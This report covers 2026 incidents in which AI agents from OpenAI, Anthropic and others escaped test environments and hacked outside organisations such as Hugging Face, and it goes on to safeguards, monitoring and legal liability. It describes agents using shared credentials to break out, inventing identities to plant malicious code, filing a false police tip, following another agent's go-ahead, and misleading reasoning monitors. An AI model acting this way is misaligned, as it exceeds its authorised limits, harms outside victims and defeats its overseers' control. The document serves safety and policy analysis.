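|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Cyber classifiers, the instructions that customers' models run with, automatic review of risky actions, monitoring of the models' reasoning | An isolated test environment, network controls, security alerts | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
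| Anthropic's four break-ins during Irregular's tests | Cyber classifiers; the network isolation that Anthropic thought it had | Safety training in at least three of the four; a false statement that there was no internet | One model stopped itself; Anthropic found all four later in its records |
| AISI's hacking exercise, July | Cyber classifiers and network isolation, both on purpose | Monitoring for unusual data transfers | Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing |
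| OpenAI's research model, September | A correct network configuration | The monitoring that OpenAI had required since August | OpenAI contained the incident and paused training |

The missing safeguards would probably have made a large difference. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the records of its first three incidents and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the ones that monitor Claude Code when it runs unattended would have blocked two. But a test of hacking ability with the classifiers on would mostly measure the classifiers, so testers will keep switching them off.

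Approved organisations use Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber blocks, and in August Anthropic was still preparing safety practices for those organisations. Cyber classifiers also don't cover every unauthorised act. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages, and it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam. Filling in a public form isn't hacking, so a classifier that looks for hacking would presumably have let it through.

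### Training a model to stay within its task

Safety training was the only safeguard still on in Anthropic's first three incidents, and it did not prevent them. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty set-up. It withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the records with altered evidence.

Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped its attack in what looked like the most hopeful result in July, but it continued the attack in most of the re-runs, so the earlier result may have been luck.

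In the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic similarly found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even when the company told the model that the developers were real, the Associated Press reports.

Newer models do better, but still not well. In a simulated copy of the test in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious package, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate what they would do on the real internet. However, Mythos 5 had also written that its surroundings were simulated when they were not.

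Training tasks that reward cheating seem to cause part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. This is good evidence that such tasks can cause this behavior, but it does not show how much they contributed to the actual incidents.

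Anthropic began trying to remove these tasks before the incidents. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example of why that distrust matters. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission.

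The easiest measure is to write better instructions. Anthropic now asks testers to list the permitted targets and to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". A false description gives a model a reason to treat every real website as part of the test, while an order still applies if someone leaves internet access on. A model also needs a way to stop, which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did not have when it tried to abort its task.

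### Containment and credentials

Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, which failed in all four incidents.

OpenAI's environment was harder to leave. It had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July after agents had taken control of it, but by 8 July agents had found another way through it. A test machine's isolation therefore depends on everything it can reach, including services that nobody regards as part of the test.

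A shared credential made the damage worse. Many of OpenAI's research workloads had the same one for that service, and agents used it to gain administrator rights. A separate, narrowly limited credential for each workload would have reduced the agents' initial access and made their activity easier to trace, though it would not have fixed the underlying flaw. OpenAI has removed the shared credential and now puts two independent layers of network isolation around its riskiest workloads. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with permanent access to its most sensitive systems and blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

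Anthropic also set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should check the isolation before every test.
- The model should first try to break out of the environment, under close supervision and with no internet connection, and report if it succeeds.
- Testers should confirm that each task has a solution.
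- A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise should watch each run and end it if the model crosses them.

These rules make tests less realistic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that real attackers use the internet, so some threats are hard to simulate without it. As a compromise, Anthropic considers internet access case by case, depending on whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its bounds. That seems reasonable for a single supervised run, but reliable detection and stopping are harder to guarantee when a tester runs thousands of simulations in two or three days, as Irregular typically does.

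### Monitoring, and someone who can stop a run

OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July. A critic quoted in IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting the internal service and still did not add the monitoring that would have caught the next attempt. The record supports much of this criticism. For example, on 27 June the on-call team advised there was no need to stop the ExploitGym run.

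OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and of its coding agents, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they ought to recognise it.

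A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, and they missed the worst one. Mythos 5 had written at length that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behavior.

Misconduct is especially hard to spot in hacking tests, since nearly everything the model does would set off an alarm elsewhere. Irregular estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that caught every real incident and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other runs would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. AISI's incident was easier to detect because its staff noticed unusual data leaving a test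 system and did not have to judge whether the hacking was legitimate.

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the default was to let the run continue unless staff established that the alarm was real.

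A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters. It would be far too slow against an agent that already had a working exploit. The PaperCut attacker's agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. OpenAI is therefore working towards automatic shutdown, and Anthropic's new classifier blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and then calls a person.

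### What the changes cost the developers

OpenAI has paused training work at least three times. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. In August it announced that, for the models it meant to release, it had paused for two weeks the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, called reinforcement learning. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

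The September pause came after the research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It covered both training and internal use of the most advanced models. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", but OpenAI has not said how much the delays cost. The paper quantifies one lasting burden, monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company that monitored everything at that rate would use about a sixth of its total computing capacity on monitoring (0.2 / 1.2), which is a strong temptation to monitor less if a competitor does not monitor everything.

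OpenAI made the most visible commercial sacrifice on 28 September, when it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The Associated Press reports that the model had become much better at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behavior. The series has continued, as AISI has also tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

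In September OpenAI also proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The requirement would move the decision earlier, since holding back a finished model doesn't prevent attacks during training, when several of OpenAI's incidents happened. How much it would achieve depends on who judges the case, because a developer that approves its own safety case has only made a more detailed promise.

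Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and later resumed them under the new rules. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. Its largest diversion of staff came earlier. From April, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and the product teams paused work on most new features. Anthropic made that change because Mythos was a likely target for thieves, not in response to the incidents. Anthropic concedes that this effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms.

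### Irregular's errors

Irregular attributes the best documented incident to human error. Its engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional, and their background check missed a little-known real website with the same name. Irregular had also unintentionally given the test environment internet access. It has since disabled the test, expanded its manual review and formed a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to check invented names again before each run, because someone can register a matching website at any time.

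Irregular's account is less satisfactory on how much damage occurred. It wrote in August that all the later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular gave no total. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) adds that Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so one badly chosen name can't explain them all. OpenAI and Meta had also reported break-ins during Irregular's tests. In September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during Irregular's tests.

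Irregular also argues that the case shows nothing notable about any particular model's behavior, because the website was so easy to break into. Anthropic's re-runs contradict this. The easy break-in explains why the models succeeded, but Anthropic found large differences in how readily they stopped once they had evidence that a target was real or off limits.

### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have checked the models' behavior more closely than the companies' repairs. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sightings in May and the decision of 27 June, the events that reflect worst on OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI supplied fuller records in mid-August, which METR (2026) says greatly strengthened its report. Anthropic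 has given METR wider access for its own review, for an initial eight weeks, including interviews with employees and records from outside the period of the incidents.

The most useful outside check so far is a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported that it had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

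During the September pause, OpenAI tested its strengthened environments by having teams of agents try to break out. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws and configuration errors, which OpenAI says it fixed. It also says that no route to the internet was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. That doesn't rule out hidden routes that were harder to use, or trivial ones that its monitors could see.

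The September incident came less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent a repeat, so the new containment had already failed once. The response had improved, since OpenAI contained the incident itself and stopped training. Other incidents that came to light in the autumn happened before the changes, so they are not evidence against them. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics site in June, and Claude sent its false police tip in July. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

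The small number of known cases since August is not yet reassuring either. Anthropic didn't find a January break-in until August because its first search missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about.

### Defences that work against both kinds of attacker

An organisation under attack can control only what its own systems accept, because it can't retrain the model, read its reasoning or stop its run. The advantage is that these controls don't depend on who is attacking. A login page rejects a wrong password whether it comes from a thief, a spy or an AI agent that has mistaken the site for part of a test.

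The 2026 incidents suggest that ordinary precautions would have stopped several unauthorised attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude got into its first three victims' systems without any complex vulnerability, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. Gemini guessed a password at one company and found credentials for its other two victims in a public repository. Criminals who use ARTEX look for the same kinds of weakness.

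- **Closing exposed services** removes the target. An agent that scans 9,000 systems, as Anthropic's research model did, can't break into a service that it can't reach.
- **Limiting credentials** reduces what an intruder gains from any one of them. Agents found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that allowed changes to users' accounts. Credentials that expired quickly or allowed only reading would have been worth much less, to the agents or to a thief.
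- **Limiting request rates** slows guessing and bulk copying. The attackers in the ConnectWise campaign made more than 151,000 password guesses on 327 accounts, all of them unsuccessful. If each account had accepted only five guesses an hour, an invented limit, that many guesses would have taken almost four days, which gives a security team time to notice.

Each measure has gaps. A rate limit does nothing against a valid stolen password, and little against a campaign like PaperCut's, in which each victim may receive only a handful of requests. Closing unnecessary services doesn't protect those an organisation has to keep open. Hugging Face has to accept files from the public, and OpenAI's agents got in partly through previously unknown flaws in how it processed them. Against that kind of attack, the remaining protection is limiting how far an intruder can get from the first server.

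OpenAI recommends several independent controls against both human and AI attackers. The Forescout manager writing in TechRadar adds that organisations should require authorisation when an agent attempts a high-impact action. That advice also suits a company running its own agents, because the model's developer may never learn of their mistakes.

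## Who is legally responsible for an attack carried out by AI?

A person who uses AI to break into a computer is as guilty as someone who does it without AI. When an AI system breaks in and nobody told it to, there may be no one to convict, because the main hacking laws require intent. American regulators have turned to consumer law, but as of early December 2026 there were no reports of a court ruling on whether that law applies.

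### When a person meant to break in

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, whatever tool is used. The people behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign intended every break-in they approved, even though Claude did most of the tactical work.

An old case suggests that attackers are still liable when they let software choose their victims. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many of the machines it reached. He had not picked those machines, and he argued that he had not meant to damage them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. By the same reasoning, the operator of exploit_agent would be guilty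 of the break-ins it carried out without waiting for his approval, though catching him would be harder than establishing his guilt.

### When nobody meant to

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but that the matter is more complex when the intruder is an AI agent. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, several law firms have told clients that no court has yet considered how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion.

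The closest ruling came on 5 August, when a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) against Perplexity, an AI search company whose agents had covertly entered private Amazon customer accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling gives little guidance on an agent that acts on no one's behalf.

Prosecutors could try to charge the company, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees" (scienter is the legal term for a guilty state of mind). OpenAI's staff knew by 27 June that something unusual was happening in the test, and on 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal server. That might support a charge of recklessness, but even the CFAA's provisions on reckless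 damage require intentional access, and nothing published suggests that any employee wanted the agents to enter another company's systems.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". The cases differ in law because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's testers thought they had confined their agent.

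British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and raises the question of whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. Such an offence would cover the July break-in without prosecutors having to prove that anyone intended it. It could also apply to people who test models for dangerous abilities, including the UK's AI Security Institute, whose agents strayed outside their intended limits in July.

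Negligence, a civil claim, doesn't require intent either. The victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, writes that OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face. But he adds that the law treats a break-in by an AI agent "very differently, at least for now", as quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* An employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer was careful, whereas the victim of a break-in by an AI agent has to prove that the developer itself was careless.

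The warnings OpenAI missed would help a victim prove that, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said his company will not take legal action. Other victims might not find it worthwhile to sue, because the known losses are small and California's courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, which could include much of the cost of cleaning up after an intruder. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design.

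### California's suit against OpenAI

Under consumer law, a state can sue without proving intent to hack or waiting for a victim. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two claims.

California's first claim uses its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning it affects a community or a considerable number of people.

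In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

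OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that California's suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have encountered (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists the technical and independent reports among the steps he cited.

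Anthropic's and Google's incidents confirm the point about other laboratories, but it is a weak answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public. That claim looks like the state's strongest. The nuisance claim is weaker because the harm so far fell on a few organisations, and the state has to rely largely on what might happen next. American courts have also disagreed about how far nuisance law extends to dangerous products. California's courts accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021.

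The penalties may matter less than the court orders California is seeking. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than OpenAI was spending per day in the autumn on reviewing its records for misbehaving agents. If the judge instead counted each customer whom the company misled as a violation, the total could be far larger. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and to change them.

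Four non-profit groups had sued days earlier under the same statute. Their case answers Pusateri's objection because it names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies along with OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders and relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about AI. The groups must also show that they lost money or property, which the law requires of private plaintiffs.

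### The other inquiries

On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The FTC has announced no findings. Its usual remedy for a first offence is an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order.

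In Australia, the main complaint was that OpenAI had been slow to disclose a breach. One of its agents had entered a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first and now accepted that it should notify people even when it has only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

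The Australian government was considering whether the breach broke Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents, a rule that OpenAI said it would welcome. Unlike American law, Australian criminal law lets prosecutors prove a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture tolerated or led to the offence. Bonta alleges something similar in California. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that an AI agent's act counts as the company's own.

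### How the rules define the two risks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. It defines cyber offence, a form of misuse, as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors. Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

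California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. They also include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

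The cyberattack clause therefore depends on how autonomously the AI carried out the attack, not on who chose the aim. The table applies both sets of definitions to three cases, assuming each had done enough damage to qualify.

| Case | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002: people approved each break-in | Cyber offence | Probably neither clause |
| exploit_agent: a criminal set it up, then it attacked alone | Cyber offence | Cyberattack without oversight |
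| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Loss of control, perhaps also cyber offence | Cyberattack without oversight, and evading control |

A devastating attack in which skilled people steered an AI at each key point would fall outside SB 53's list, although the law covers expert-level help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Hugging Face break-in matches the wording of two clauses but caused far less damage than the law's threshold. That probably helps explain why Bonta sued under a general consumer statute rather than the state's AI law.

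The EU rules have a different gap because they apply to models that a company places on the European market. OpenAI never meant to release the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 covers internal tests because it applies to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model.

The White House accord of 29 September, which six technology companies signed with President Trump, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a victim can't sue under it. But a company that publicly promises controls and doesn't maintain them could face a claim of deception like California's.

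### Should a developer answer for its customers?

Several lawsuits already seek to hold OpenAI responsible for a user's actions, though they concern violence rather than hacking. In California, a woman says OpenAI knew that her stalker, a ChatGPT user, was dangerous. Her claims include negligent entrustment, the rule that someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person they know is unfit to have it can be liable for the result (Doe, *Complaint*, 2026). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the killer's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

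The argument for extending this to hacking is that the provider is often the only party a victim can get compensation from, since state hackers won't pay and most criminals don't have the money. The provider of a closed model also sees every request and can close a user's account. Claude flagged nine policy violations by the amateur who went on to break into 14 companies, and a victim's lawyer would ask why he still had access.

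There are three good objections to holding a developer liable when a thief uses its AI. First, the thief chose to steal, and courts have traditionally been slow to blame a supplier for a buyer's crime. Second, the provider may have had no way to know that the user was a thief, since the researchers who studied that amateur's logs triggered several violations themselves. Third, causation may be hard to prove. Suppose a thief would succeed in 20 attempts out of 100 without AI and in 30 with it. Only 10 of the 30 successful thefts are due to the AI, so in any one of them the AI probably made no difference. A civil claim normally has to show that it probably did, which would require the model to more than double the thief's chances. The first and third objections don't apply when a developer's own agent breaks in, because no thief is involved and the attack would not have happened without the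 agent.

These differences justify holding developers to a stricter standard for attacks by their own systems than for attacks by their customers. Weil's comparison with employees supports this, because a company that runs thousands of agents chooses their tasks, access and monitoring, while the victim chooses none of it. For misuse by customers, a fairer test would be what the provider knew, or would have known with reasonable monitoring, and what it then did. If the test counted only what the provider actually knew, it would reward providers for not monitoring.

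Holding developers liable has drawbacks even when their own agents carry out the attack. If every incident a company reports can become a count in a lawsuit, the company has a reason to search its records less thoroughly. This is one argument for making reports compulsory. Strict liability for providers could also push both attackers and honest users towards open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor how they are used. Victims can't collect more than a company and its insurers are able to pay. The non-profits' complaint cites a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover.
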